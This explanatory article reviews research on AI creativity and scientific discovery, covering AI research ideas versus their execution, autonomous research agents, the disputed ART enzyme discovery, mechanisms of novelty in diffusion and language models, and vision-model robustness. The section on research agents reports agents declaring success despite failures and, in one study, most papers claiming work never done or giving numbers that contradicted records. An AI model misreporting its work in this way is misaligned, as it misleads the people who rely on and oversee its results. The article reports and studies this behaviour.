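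The proof also raised a question of credit. Wood points out that the AI paper left out closely related earlier work. We would assume that a human author who did that hadn't known about the work, but the model had probably learned from at least some of it. Human authors now also have to decide how to credit AI. Epoch AI's *AI in math* found that 25% of new mathematics preprints in August 2026 acknowledged using AI, up from 4% in April, and that 6% credited it with a substantial contribution to the research.

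## Can AI systems come up with research ideas that hold up when carried out?

Some AI-generated ideas hold up, but AI systems are better at proposing research than at carrying it out to a convincing result. In the best-known comparison, experts rated AI ideas as more novel than those of human researchers, but rated the AI ideas much lower after someone had carried them out. By 2026, AI agents could do nearly all the programming for a research project, but they gave up on promising directions too early and stuck with weak ones.

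Suppose a doctoral student wants chatbots to admit more often that they don't know an answer. She may think of twenty approaches in an afternoon. She then has to choose one worth three months of her time, run fair tests, and notice when the plan needs to change. A person or a model can be good at brainstorming and poor at the rest.

### Ideas that look new

For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) paid 49 language-technology researchers to write one proposal each within ten days. All the proposals were for new ways of prompting language models, because such projects need few resources. The competing AI agent used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from mid-2024. It looked up related papers, generated 4,000 short ideas on each of seven topics, discarded near-duplicates and expanded the rest into proposals. The model then ranked these proposals by repeatedly picking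 the better of two. A language model rewrote every proposal, human or AI, in the same style to hide its source.

The 79 expert reviewers gave the AI ideas an average novelty score of 5.64 on a scale from 1 to 10, compared with 4.84 for the human ideas. This lead is moderate. If the ratings follow bell curves, a randomly chosen rating of an AI idea would be higher than one of a human idea about 62% of the time. The overall scores were nearly equal, at 4.85 for the AI ideas and 4.68 for the human ones.

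The people may not have submitted their best ideas. Of the 49 writers, 37 came up with their idea on the spot, and on average they placed it only in the top 43% of their past ideas. The agent generated many ideas and submitted only those it ranked highest, though only about 200 of each 4,000 were distinct.

Reviewers can also mistake an old idea for a new one if they don't know the earlier work. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, therefore told 13 experts to presume plagiarism and look for the source. The experts examined 50 AI-written proposals and papers. In 12 of them (24%), they found a method that matched or borrowed heavily from existing work without credit, and the original authors agreed. The share rises to 36% if it includes cases the researchers couldn't confirm because they couldn't reach the original authors. The 12 included two of the four AI proposals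 that Si and colleagues had published as examples.

Fourteen of the 50 documents were showcase examples from earlier projects. Gupta and Pruthi generated the other 36 proposals themselves, using a cheaper version of the same agent, and 7 of those (19%) were confirmed cases. The experts didn't search human proposals in the same way, so it is unclear how far this exceeds the rate for people.

### The same ideas after 100 hours of work

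Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, then had 43 researchers each carry out one randomly assigned idea from the first study. People had written 19 of the ideas and the AI agent had written 24, but the researchers did not know which kind they had. They could change details of the experiments but not the proposed method. After an average of 103 hours, they handed in their code and a short paper, which a new group of 58 experts reviewed blind.

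| Average rating (1–10) | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures, which is good evidence that the AI ideas lost their lead. The evidence that the human ideas ended up better is weak, because when the researchers counted each idea once, the remaining differences could have been due to chance.

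One reason for the fall is that reviewers who saw only a proposal often assumed that its method would work. An AI idea called "Empathetic Cascading Networks" was little better than a basic prompt for empathy when tested. Some AI proposals were also impractical. Six called for people to evaluate the results, but the researchers who carried them out switched to automatic scoring to save time and money. None of the human ideas needed this change. When Si and colleagues left those six out, the AI ideas' scores still fell significantly more than those of the human ideas.

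Both studies are dated, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet is several generations old, and they cover only one narrow kind of research. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) covered a much wider range of fields and state their conclusion in their title, *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*. They invited scientists to judge ideas that language models had derived from the scientists' own papers. The invitations covered 121,640 recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, and 6,749 scientists took part. An author is well placed to recognise a trivial extension of their own paper, but may also be inclined to prefer the direction they had in mind. As in the first study by Si and colleagues, participants judged ideas, not finished work.

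### Agents that run the whole project

Implementation used to be a serious obstacle. The review *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that the best agent of early 2025 scored 27% on a test of replicating machine-learning papers from scratch, compared with 41% for people. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* describes four research ideas given to agents built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model. Three failed during implementation or evaluation, and the agents sometimes declared success despite obvious failures.

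Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, found that newer agents had largely overcome the engineering problems. They gave an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, whose findings it couldn't look up online, and asked researchers who had written those papers to grade the results. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect distribution shift in models that work with tables of data. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 for running the model, and additional money for experiments.

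The agent repaired crashing servers, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. People had to fix one bug in the software around the model. Nine of 11 colleagues surveyed in advance expected the agent to get stuck in a loop of errors.

The human authors nonetheless rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They gave the first paper 3 out of 4 for originality and the second 2 out of 4, so a lack of new ideas wasn't the main problem. The agent's early hypotheses resembled the authors', but it tested them on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and abandoned the most ambitious ones within ten hours. In the personas project, it planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. In the other project, it tried a few signals without success and concluded that no useful signal existed, which the reviewer Viet Nguyen called "a huge leap". Both runs ended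 with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

Kirgis and colleagues can't say exactly which ability was missing. Some of them blame a lack of creativity, others poor judgement or a tendency to become locked into an early conclusion. The test covered only two papers, and the graders, who had already answered the question in their own way, knew that an AI had written the work. A second run of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software had nearly all the same failings. The researchers plan to repeat the test with newer models, which may do better.

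*Into the Unknown* (2026) covers more fields, including plasma physics and materials science. Scientists at US national laboratories each supplied an unpublished idea for following up one of their papers, with a list of conditions that a good follow-up had to meet. Nine agents wrote 15 papers each, and none of the 135 met all the conditions, which is a strict standard. But 114 also failed an integrity check, most often because the agent claimed work it had never done or gave numbers that contradicted its records.

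Kirgis and colleagues found no such misrepresentation in the runs they examined, where the agent tended to weaken its claims as the evidence came in. The difference may come from the models, the tasks or the instructions. A reader can't assume that an agent's paper accurately describes what the agent did.

AI proposals sometimes hold up in laboratory tests. The Stanford Daily's *Stanford researchers develop AI scientists for therapeutic discovery* (2026) describes the Virtual Lab, a team of AI agents that designed 92 nanobodies (small relatives of antibodies) against variants of the COVID-19 virus. Two bound well to both the newer variants and the original virus. The agents chose nanobodies over conventional antibodies, so they did more than fill in a plan. But people had chosen a goal with a clear test, since a molecule either binds or doesn't. Laboratory scientists also had to pick out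 the more interesting suggestions, because the agents had no information about the lab's equipment.

### A society of 936 agents

The largest trial ran from August to November 2026 on alphaXiv, a website for discussing preprints. Thirty-five laboratories, including some linked to Stanford and MIT, let their agents propose hypotheses, run experiments on computers and review one another's papers. People chose the general topics and set the budgets. According to Kiến Thức's *Gần 1.000 AI cùng nghiên cứu khoa học, kết quả bất ngờ*, a Vietnamese news report, 936 agents wrote 936 papers. The organisers' account of the trial has not yet passed peer review.

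To compare the papers with human work, the researchers had two AI models rate 202 of them alongside recent preprints by people, without knowing which were which. The Russian report *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026) gives the average scores out of 10:

| Criterion | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Rigour of the experiments | 9.02 | 7.00 |
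| Match between claims and evidence | 9.32 | 7.23 |
| Novelty | 7.05 | 7.45 |
| Significance | 7.04 | 7.34 |

Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026) reports that the agents introduced far fewer novel concepts than people did. The agents often picked familiar topics and made small variations on existing tests. A careful variation can get a decent novelty score without adding a new concept, which may be why the gap in novelty scores is so small.

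The scores are harder to interpret because the judges were AI systems. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites evidence that reviews by language models focus on technical validity and put less emphasis on novelty than expert reviews do. Human experts might therefore have found a novelty gap larger than 0.4 points.

The high marks for rigour also need some qualification, because a paper can look rigorous to a judge and still fail when someone reruns it. Kiến Thức reports that checks of important reviewer criticisms overturned the main conclusion in 77 of the 156 cases where they included running the code and examining the data. These papers had already drawn a serious objection, so the error rate across all 936 papers is probably lower.

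### Who found the enzyme system?

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had found an unusual system in viruses that infect bacteria. The system includes a reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. The enzyme's gene lies next to a repeating pattern of DNA that resembles one in CRISPR, the bacterial system that scientists adapted for editing genes. Anthropic named the system ART, for "array-associated reverse transcriptases".

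Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* relays Anthropic's account of the discovery. The company's biologists told Claude to search a huge DNA database for interesting new reverse transcriptases. In 21 hours, 950 agents picked out 3,500 of these enzymes, and the search narrowed to the 20 most compelling. One agent then noticed a repeating pattern. Nobody has yet shown what the discovered system does or that it can edit genes, and Anthropic hasn't published the work in a peer-reviewed journal.

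Days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen said his group had been studying the same enzymes for four years. The group hadn't published its findings but had shared key ones with Claude while using it for everyday work, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал* adds that Mestre had uploaded drafts of his thesis and of a manuscript about the enzymes. He worries that Anthropic used this material to train later models.

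Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system, that it hadn't trained Claude on users' conversations, and that its biology team had no access to them. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* notes that there is no established evidence that Anthropic used Mestre's work. Anthropic acknowledges that earlier research had identified the enzyme, and claims only the discovery of the pattern beside it.

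The two accounts are partly compatible, because a finding can be unpublished and already known to a group in Copenhagen. If Mestre is right about the dates, Claude's finding wasn't H-creative in Boden's sense, because other people had made it first, but it could still have been new to Claude. Mestre's work makes that more plausible, since his group says it reached the finding by analysing data from the same 2022 experiment that Anthropic says its AI found by itself. Outsiders would need to see Claude's training data to rule out his concern.

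### Choosing what to pursue

The ability to choose among ideas matters most when each one takes a long time to test. A single researcher working full time would need about ten years to carry out all 200 distinct ideas on one of the topics in the first study by Si and colleagues, at 103 hours per idea. Software can check a finished formal proof in mathematics, but most research has no equivalent check.

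Human experts aren't good at choosing from proposals either. When Si and colleagues split the reviewers of each idea into two halves, the halves agreed on the best and worst ideas 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The best AI judge agreed with the reviewers 53.3% of the time. In their second study, ratings before the work mostly correlated only weakly with ratings after it. So even a skilled researcher often has to start a project to find out whether the idea was good.

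This makes the response to early results especially important, and the agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues responded badly. Their AI reviewers identified many of the faults that the human authors later raised, and the agent's own reviewer never accepted a draft. But the agent gave serious and minor criticisms similar weight, and mostly added caveats when it needed a new experiment or a different approach. It also put too much trust in an outside reviewing tool that had reviewed early drafts more favorably.

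Better AI reviewers might help, and developers could use their verdicts to train agents. It is too early to say whether existing reviewers are good enough. Both papers in the study were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

Fast experiments could also make up for some poor choices, because an agent can try ten directions in the time a person needs for one. This only works if the agent tests each direction fairly. If it drops a good idea after one weak experiment, it will reach the wrong answer faster and may never learn that the experiment was at fault.

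## How can a system trained on existing data produce something new?

A system trained on existing data can produce something new because it learns patterns from the data and can apply them to cases that the data doesn't contain. This explains new combinations of familiar ideas fairly well. It is less clear whether the same mechanism can produce a new concept that changes a field.

The unit-distance proof shows that a language model can find at least some things that nobody had found before. Models learn to predict text that people have already written, so they might seem able only to copy that text or blend it into something average. *Assistance not usurpation* argues that they face an "insurmountable novelty ceiling" because they favour patterns that were frequent in their training data. Preference training does make answers more alike, which gives this view some support, but the proof means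 that the argument must be wrong somewhere.

### Sentences nobody has written

A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^94 sequences of 20 tokens. A training set of 15 trillion tokens contains at most 15 trillion of these sequences. Almost every possible sequence is therefore missing from the data, but a language model gives each one a probability above zero.

The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it, as *On the Creativity of AI Agents* sets out:

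p(text) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) × …

Suppose a model continues a sentence that starts with "The", and gives "lighthouse" a probability of 0.0002, then "filed" 0.00001, "its" 0.2 and "taxes" 0.3. The product is 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰, so it would write "The lighthouse filed its taxes" about once in eight billion attempts. Only "lighthouse" and "filed" are surprising. The other two words are likely because the model has learned how sentences about filing usually continue, and it applies this to lighthouses too, even if the training data never mentions a lighthouse filing anything. The result makes sense as a joke, unlike most random sequences of words.

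*On the Creativity of Large Language Models* (2023) suggests that writing one token at a time "seems to prevent" models from reaching transformational creativity, Boden's third kind. However, the formula above holds for any source of text. We could in principle write down the probability of Shakespeare's next sentence in the same way. The formula alone doesn't rule out any text, so any limit must come from the probabilities the model has learned.

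Even a transforming idea can be stated by recombining existing words. "More than one parallel to this line passes through this point" uses only concepts that Euclid had, but it contradicts his geometry. A language model could easily write that sentence by chance. Lobachevsky's achievement was to take it seriously and work out what followed from it.

### Why image generators don't just copy

Many image generators are diffusion models. During training, software adds random noise to real images until nothing is recognisable, and a neural network learns to undo this step by step. To make a new image, the software starts with pure noise and has the network remove it.

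The argument that AI can only copy is correct for a perfect learner. Kamb and Ganguli (2024) explain why in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*. At each step, an ideal network would estimate which training image the noisy image came from and move it towards the most likely candidates. Suppose there are only two training examples, +1 and −1, and the current noisy value is 0.1. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the chance that the value came from +1 is 55%. With a standard deviation of 0.3, the chance is 90%, and with 0.2 it is 99%. Moving the value towards +1 also makes +1 a more likely source, so the process ends in an exact copy. Quanta Magazine (2025) compares the puzzle of how these models create anything new to reassembling a shredded painting and getting a different painting.

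Kamb and Ganguli's answer is that real networks can't learn the ideal rule. They studied convolutional networks, which slide the same small filters across an image. Such a network decides how to change each pixel by looking only at a window around it (locality). It also applies the same rule everywhere (equivariance), so it can't tell where in the image the window is, except near the edges. The best it can do is guess which training patch each window came from. It can match distant windows to patches from different training images, so the finished picture is a mosaic of familiar patches that fit their neighbours.

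In their simplest example, the training set is one black image and one white image, and the windows are 3 by 3 pixels. The finished image can be any pattern in which each pixel matches the majority colour in its window. Vertical stripes at least two pixels wide meet this condition. If we divide a 32-by-32 image into 16 pairs of columns and make each pair black or white, we already get 2^16, or 65,536, permitted images from a training set of two.

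To test the theory, the researchers gave the same starting noise to their formulas and to trained networks. The median r² between the two results, where 1 is a perfect match, ranged from 0.89 to 0.96, depending on the network and which of four collections of small images they used. They had to take the window size, which shrinks as the image takes shape, from the trained networks. The theory also reproduces typical mistakes such as trousers with three legs. In the late stages the windows are less than about five pixels wide, so one part of the image can turn into a leg however many legs there are elsewhere.

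The mosaic theory fits networks with attention less well, since attention lets distant parts of an image influence each other and so violates the theory's assumption of locality. For one such network, the theory's median r² was 0.77, compared with 0.48 for a theory in which the network only copies training images. The mosaic theory therefore explains part of what these networks produce, but not how attention turns patches into coherent objects.

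In July 2026, Google publicised a different explanation, given in Chen (2026), *Towards demystifying the creativity of diffusion models*, which also uses the example of +1 and −1. Late in the process, the ideal rule moves every value below 0 to −1 and every value above 0 to +1. Networks have trouble learning this abrupt change at 0, partly because a common training technique called weight decay keeps their parameters small. They learn a more gradual change instead, so values near 0 move slowly and can end up between the two examples. With images, this smoothing mainly weakens the pull towards individual training images. The pull towards realistic images in general remains strong, so the result can be new without being blurry.

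Chen uses "creativity" to mean generating new data instead of memorised data. The mathematics explains that kind of novelty, at least in simple settings, and he calls the work an initial effort. The work doesn't show that anyone would value the images, although some coverage presented it as mathematical proof that AI is creative. Tom May objects in Creative Bloq's *Google thinks maths proves its AI is genuinely creative… but is it?* that interpolating between images isn't the same as having something to say.

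Failing to learn the ideal rule isn't enough for good results either. Levine and Weiss (2026), in *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity*, trained several versions of a network on the same 1,000 photographs of faces. They varied the number of pooling layers, which shrink the image inside the network so that each output pixel depends on a larger area. With four layers, the network mostly copied its training images. With three, the usual number, it produced new and fairly realistic faces, and with two, the faces were badly distorted. Other small changes to the network made the faces blurry. Locality alone therefore can't explain useful novelty, which also depends on how well the network's design suits the images. People chose the usual design, presumably because it gave good pictures.

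Under either explanation, a model stays close to its data. A model that has seen only a black image and a white one could produce stripes by Kamb and Ganguli's mechanism and grey by Chen's, but neither would produce red.

### Proposing and testing

A system can go further from its data if something outside the model checks its proposals. Google DeepMind's FunSearch, published in 2023, does this with computer programs. People first write a program that scores any proposed solution. The software then repeats four steps:

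1. It picks some of the best programs so far and puts them in a prompt.
2. A language model writes a new variation.
3. The software runs the new program and scores the result.
4. It stores the program if it works, so that it can serve as a starting point later.

AlphaEvolve, a successor from 2025, uses a similar loop to improve larger programs.

One of FunSearch's results can be explained with the card game SET. Each of the game's 81 cards has four features, such as colour and shape, with three possible values each. Three cards form a "set" if each feature is either the same on all three or different on all three. The largest collection without a set has 20 cards. Mathematicians also study versions with more features. With eight features, there are 6,561 cards, and the largest known collection without a set had 496 until FunSearch found one with 512. Since any two cards determine the third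 card of their set, a computer can confirm that this collection contains no set by checking its 130,816 pairs.

The loop is powerful because improvements accumulate. Suppose a good program needs five changes, and the model proposes each with a probability of one in a thousand. Getting all five at once would take about 10^15 attempts. If the software keeps each change when it appears, about 5,000 attempts are enough. But this only works if every change raises the score on its own. The software may well discard a change that lowers the score until a second one is added.

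The quality of the checker also matters. Aletheia, the Google DeepMind system behind the search through 700 Erdős problems, has one component that proposes a solution, a second that checks it for errors and a third that revises it. The checker is also an AI and can accept a bad argument. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind's research AI occasionally solves what humans can't*, only 6.5% of Aletheia's answers were useful.

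A search of this kind can reach programs unlike anything in the training data, including ones that use an unfamiliar method. But people choose the score, and it stays fixed during the search. FunSearch could find a larger collection of cards, but it had no way to replace that goal with a more interesting question about the cards.

### Does reward training add new solutions?

Developers can also use a checker during training, by rewarding a model for correct answers. This makes models better at solving problems on the first attempt, but researchers disagree about whether it teaches the models new solutions or only makes them more likely to produce solutions they could already have found with enough attempts.

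They study this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Imagine a test with 100 problems. Before reward training, the model (called the base model) has a 5% chance of solving any of them on each attempt. Afterwards, it has a 90% chance on 60 of the problems and no chance on the other 40. These are the average results:

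| Attempts per problem | Base model | After reward training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 54% |
| 10 | 40% | 60% |
| 18 | 60% | 60% |
| 100 | 99% | 60% |

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), by Yue and colleagues, reports that models trained with reinforcement learning solved more problems in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning than their base models when given one attempt, but fewer when given many. The reasoning that the trained models used was already among the texts that the base models could produce. By contrast, distillation, in which a model learns from the output of a stronger one, could add new patterns of reasoning.

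When k is large, lucky guesses can inflate the base model's score. If the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, someone who guesses at random 1,000 times has a 63% chance of being right at least once. Programming problems are much harder to solve by guessing. The study dates from April 2025, so its findings may not apply to the models that produced the mathematical results of 2026.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues the opposite, that reward training can take a model beyond its base model if it follows a curriculum, which usually means starting with easy problems and moving on to harder ones. The order might matter because the model needs some successes to learn from. Suppose a hard problem takes ten steps, and the base model gets each one right 10% of the time. It will solve the problem about once in ten billion attempts, so it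 will almost never receive a reward. If training on easier problems first raises its success on each step to 80%, it will solve the hard one about 11% of the time, and training can improve it from there.

Whether such training has "added" a solution depends partly on what "added" means. The base model already gave the solution a probability above zero, as it does for every text, but nobody would have found it by asking the base model ten billion times. Such training could also produce a new concept if the concept helped to solve the training problems, but it would not reward a concept that only proved useful years later.

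### Is there a ceiling at 0.25?

David Cropley, a professor of engineering innovation at the University of South Australia, claims that the creativity of language models has a mathematical limit. He calculated a maximum of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1 and concluded that these models can never reach professional standards under current design principles (University of South Australia, 2025).

Dolan (2025), in *A mathematical ceiling limits generative AI to amateur-level creativity*, describes the calculation. Cropley defines creativity as effectiveness times novelty. A word is effective if it is likely in its context, and its novelty is the inverse of its effectiveness. If p is the probability of the word, this gives

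C = p(1 − p) = 1/4 − (p − 1/2)²

The squared term can't be negative, so C is at most 1/4, which it reaches when p is 0.5. After "The cat sat on the", a word such as "mat" might have a probability of 0.9, giving a C of 0.09. A nonsensical ending with a probability of 0.01 would have a C of about 0.01.

The arithmetic is correct, but nobody can score above 0.25 when we define novelty as one minus effectiveness. If we estimated the probability of each word in a great novel and applied the same formula, the novelist would face the same limit. People can reach 1 on this scale only if we score their novelty and effectiveness separately, and then we should score the models that way too.

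A word's probability is also a poor measure of novelty. A good model will continue "48,271,906,335 plus 71,530,284,418 is" with the correct sum almost every time, even if nobody has ever written that sum down. The answer isn't creative, but it shows that a model can assign a high probability to something new. The formula also doesn't work for whole texts. If every word in a 100-word story has a probability of 0.5, the story has a probability of about 8 × 10⁻³¹. The formula would put its novelty at almost 1 and its effectiveness at almost 0, and would give nearly every other story the same scores, whether good or bad.

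How well an unlikely word fits can depend on what comes later. Brandt's *Amplifying the Anomaly* describes how people make an improbable idea plausible by building on it. If the story about the lighthouse later introduces an accountant who specialises in buildings, the tax return fits. Brandt thinks language models tend to avoid such risks, so he partly agrees with Cropley about how they behave. But his account of how good ideas come about conflicts with a formula that scores each word when it first appears.

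Novelty and usefulness do seem to trade off somewhat. In *CreativityNeuro* (2026), ratings of originality and usefulness for answers to the Alternative Uses Test had a correlation of −0.49, whereas Cropley's formula requires −1. Originality therefore accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in usefulness, so an answer can still do well on both.

*Death of the Novel(ty)* (Saakyan, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar assumption on fiction. Twenty-six professional writers judged expressions in 50 passages from *The New Yorker* and 50 by two open models, OLMo and OLMo-2. An expression counted as creative if it was novel, made sense on its own and fitted its context. The researchers also calculated how improbable each expression was, based on how often its word sequences occur in the models' training data.

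Improbability is a useful but unreliable sign of creativity. Improbable expressions were more likely to be creative, but raters judged those in the most improbable quarter to be creative only about 9% of the time. About 25% of the creative expressions were less improbable than average, including "That's the bottom of the heart, where blood gathers", which a writer praised as vivid and emotionally foreshadowing.

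The same study partly supports Cropley. In OLMo-2's text, the more improbable an expression was, the less likely it was to fit its context. The effect was weaker for OLMo and absent in the human writing. These models may therefore face a trade-off between improbability and fit that skilled writers can avoid, though this is a tendency and doesn't set a fixed maximum for creativity. GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 also produced fewer creative expressions than the human authors, but the researchers tested only five passages from each model.

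Cropley's argument is better supported when it concerns settings such as temperature. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes how raising the temperature increases variety but makes a model less reliable about facts. This limits what we can achieve by adjusting a given model's randomness. Further training can get around this limit by making good, unusual answers more likely, and a search with a checker can do so by picking them out from thousands of bad ones.

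### New concepts

Some researchers at AI companies also think that current systems lack something important. In *« Les IA ne savent pas sauter »* (Imperatrice, 2026), Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind says that they can't make the intellectual "leap" to a new idea. Demis Hassabis, who leads the company, reserves "true creativity" for a system that can formulate a new concept rather than merely extrapolate from what people already know. *Demis Hassabis on the link between AI for art and AI* (Albergotti, 2026) describes his proposed "Einstein test", which is whether a model could rediscover relativity from only the evidence that Einstein had, and gives the answer as "Probably not".

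A model can state a new concept by combining old words into a new definition. It may be harder to tell which of many possible definitions deserves years of work. FunSearch and reward training both depend on a quick way to recognise success, and nobody has a quick way to judge the value of a concept. Hassabis suspects that a model would also need to understand the physical world better than it can from text alone.

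A fair version of the Einstein test would need a model trained only on text written before relativity, which is much scarcer than modern text. The test is also very demanding, since nearly all the physicists of Einstein's time had access to the same evidence and didn't discover relativity. A model could therefore fail it and still be as creative as most experts.

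## Do vision systems recognise what people recognise when images are changed?

Vision systems often do. The best systems can name objects in noisy, rotated or low-contrast photographs more accurately than people who see each picture for a fifth of a second. But people and systems get different pictures wrong, and most systems do worse than people when an object's overall shape is the only clue.

### Changing the pictures

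Most tests start from photographs with known labels, often from ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories. Researchers blur the photographs, add noise, lower the contrast or turn them upside down. They can make many of these changes in small steps to find where recognition starts to fail. Other tests use sketches, silhouettes, or images that combine the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as a teapot covered in fur.

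Odd poses are easiest to produce with computer graphics. In *ShapeY*, Nam, Rios and Mel (2026) rendered 200 three-dimensional objects from many viewpoints, producing 341 greyscale images of each object and 68,200 in total. The test measures which other image a system places closest to a given one. A system that recognises shapes should place a chair seen from above near the same chair seen from the side.

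The least artificial test uses new, unaltered photographs of familiar kinds of object, which may come from different cameras, places or years.

A system with a high ordinary score tends to do well on changed images too, so it can be hard to tell whether it is robust or just good. Taori and colleagues proposed a correction in 2020, in *Measuring robustness to natural distribution shifts in image classification*. They defined effective robustness as

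effective robustness = accuracy on changed images − accuracy predicted from the ordinary score

The prediction comes from a line fitted to many standard models. Suppose this line is 1.2 × (ordinary score) − 28, and we test three systems on new photographs (all the numbers are invented):

| System | Ordinary score | New photographs | Predicted | Effective robustness | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
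| A | 70% | 56% | 56% | 0 | 20% |
| B | 85% | 74% | 74% | 0 | 13% |
| C | 75% | 70% | 62% | +8 points | 7% |

B does only as well as we would expect from its ordinary score, even though its relative drop makes it look more robust than A. Only C has effective robustness. B is still the better choice for labelling new photographs, because it gets more of them right. Researchers usually stretch the scale near 0% and 100% before fitting the line, because otherwise the line can predict impossible scores, such as −4% for a system with an ordinary score of 20%.

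### Ninety people in a dark room

The standard comparison between vision models and people is *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021). Ninety people made 85,120 judgements about 17 kinds of changed image. Each image appeared for 200 milliseconds before a noise pattern replaced it. The person then chose one of 16 categories, such as chair, dog or airplane, so guessing would score about 6%. The researchers also tested 52 models.

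The researchers kept the viewing time short because most of these models process an image in a single pass, whereas the brain can keep processing what it has seen. People might do better with more time, so a model that outperforms them in these tests may not outperform people who can look for longer.

Standard networks trained on ImageNet alone scored below people. More training data helped most. Networks of ordinary design came much closer to human scores after training on 14 million to 940 million images, and one called Noisy Student, trained on 300 million, beat the human average by a large margin. A vision transformer, a type of network built on attention, also beat people after training on 14 million images. Training without labels made little difference.

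The researchers also measured error consistency, which shows how far two observers fail on the same images. Suppose A and B are right at rates p_A and p_B. If their mistakes are unrelated, they will both be right or both be wrong on this share of images:

p_exp = p_A × p_B + (1 − p_A)(1 − p_B)

If p_obs is the share on which they really are both right or both wrong, then

error consistency = (p_obs − p_exp) / (1 − p_exp)

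Suppose a person and a model each get 80 of 100 images right. We would expect them to match, with both right or both wrong, on 68 images by chance. If 12 of their 20 mistakes fall on the same images, they match on 84, and their error consistency is (84 − 68)/(100 − 68), or 0.5. It would be 1 if all 20 mistakes coincided and 0 if only four did. The correction for chance is important because two observers who are each right 95% of the time must match on at least 90% of images, even if they never fail on the same one.

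People's mistakes resembled other people's much more than they resembled the models'. Most models failed on the same images as each other, even when their designs and training methods differed. Noisy Student was highly accurate, but its mistakes matched people's poorly. CLIP, which had learned to match 400 million web images with text, was the most human-like model, but its mistakes still matched people's much less closely than two people's mistakes matched each other.

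People were more robust than the models on sketches, silhouettes, outlines, blurred images and images with conflicting shape and texture, and more accurate models made more human-like mistakes on these. On the other 12 kinds of image, the best models outscored people, but more accurate models didn't make more human-like mistakes. The models may have succeeded there by using details that people ignore.

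### Has the model seen it before?

More data may help simply because larger training sets are more likely to include images like those in the test. A sketch is out-of-distribution for a network trained only on photographs, but a collection of 400 million web images almost certainly contains sketches. The more closely the test images resemble the training images (their train-test similarity), the less we can infer from a high score about how the system would handle unfamiliar images.

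Geirhos and colleagues say in a footnote that CLIP was unlikely to have seen many of their exact distortions in training, but had probably seen more greyscale and low-contrast images than the ImageNet networks had. CLIP's score on sketches is still good evidence that it can recognise sketches, which may be all a user needs. It is weaker evidence that CLIP could handle an entirely new style of drawing.

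Better labels probably don't explain CLIP's results. After CLIP relabelled all 1.3 million ImageNet images, a standard network trained on the new labels was no more robust than usual. CLIP's training method also worked badly with a standard convolutional network, so the design of the network seems to matter as well as the data. These experiments don't show how much of CLIP's performance comes from having seen similar images.

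People have a similar advantage because most adults have already seen thousands of sketches and cartoons. It would be odd to compare them with a model processing one for the first time.

The human-centred scale of Xu and colleagues gets around part of this problem by ranking distortions by how hard people find them. They convert each accuracy a to a logit, ln(a/(1 − a)), which spreads out scores near the top of the scale, and then calculate

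Δ = (average logit on changed images − average logit on unchanged images) / standard deviation on unchanged images

On unchanged images, the average logit was 2.14 (about 89% accuracy), with a standard deviation of 0.28. If blur reduces people's accuracy to 70%, the logit is about 0.85 and Δ is about −4.6. At 50% accuracy, Δ is about −7.6. Blur and loss of contrast therefore count as equally hard when they reduce people's accuracy to the same level, even if the resulting pictures look very different.

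The researchers used this scale to sort the distortions in most of the human data from the 2021 study into four levels. People were only guessing at the hardest level, so the researchers left it out when they compared 31 models with people, because a model can't meaningfully share people's mistakes if those mistakes are random.

On moderately difficult images, convolutional networks made more human-like mistakes than vision transformers did. On very difficult images, vision transformers made the more human-like mistakes, and with heavy blur or noise the error consistency between convolutional networks and people was close to zero. Averaging over all the distortions would have hidden this reversal. Models trained on both images and text, such as CLIP, did comparatively well at both levels of difficulty.

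Xu and colleagues also compared the wrong answers that people and models gave. A poorly lit dog that looks like a bear to one person may well look like a bear to another. With moderate distortions, several models gave the same wrong answer as a person almost as often as another person did. But when the researchers combined this measure with error consistency, no model's similarity to people came close to the similarity between two people.

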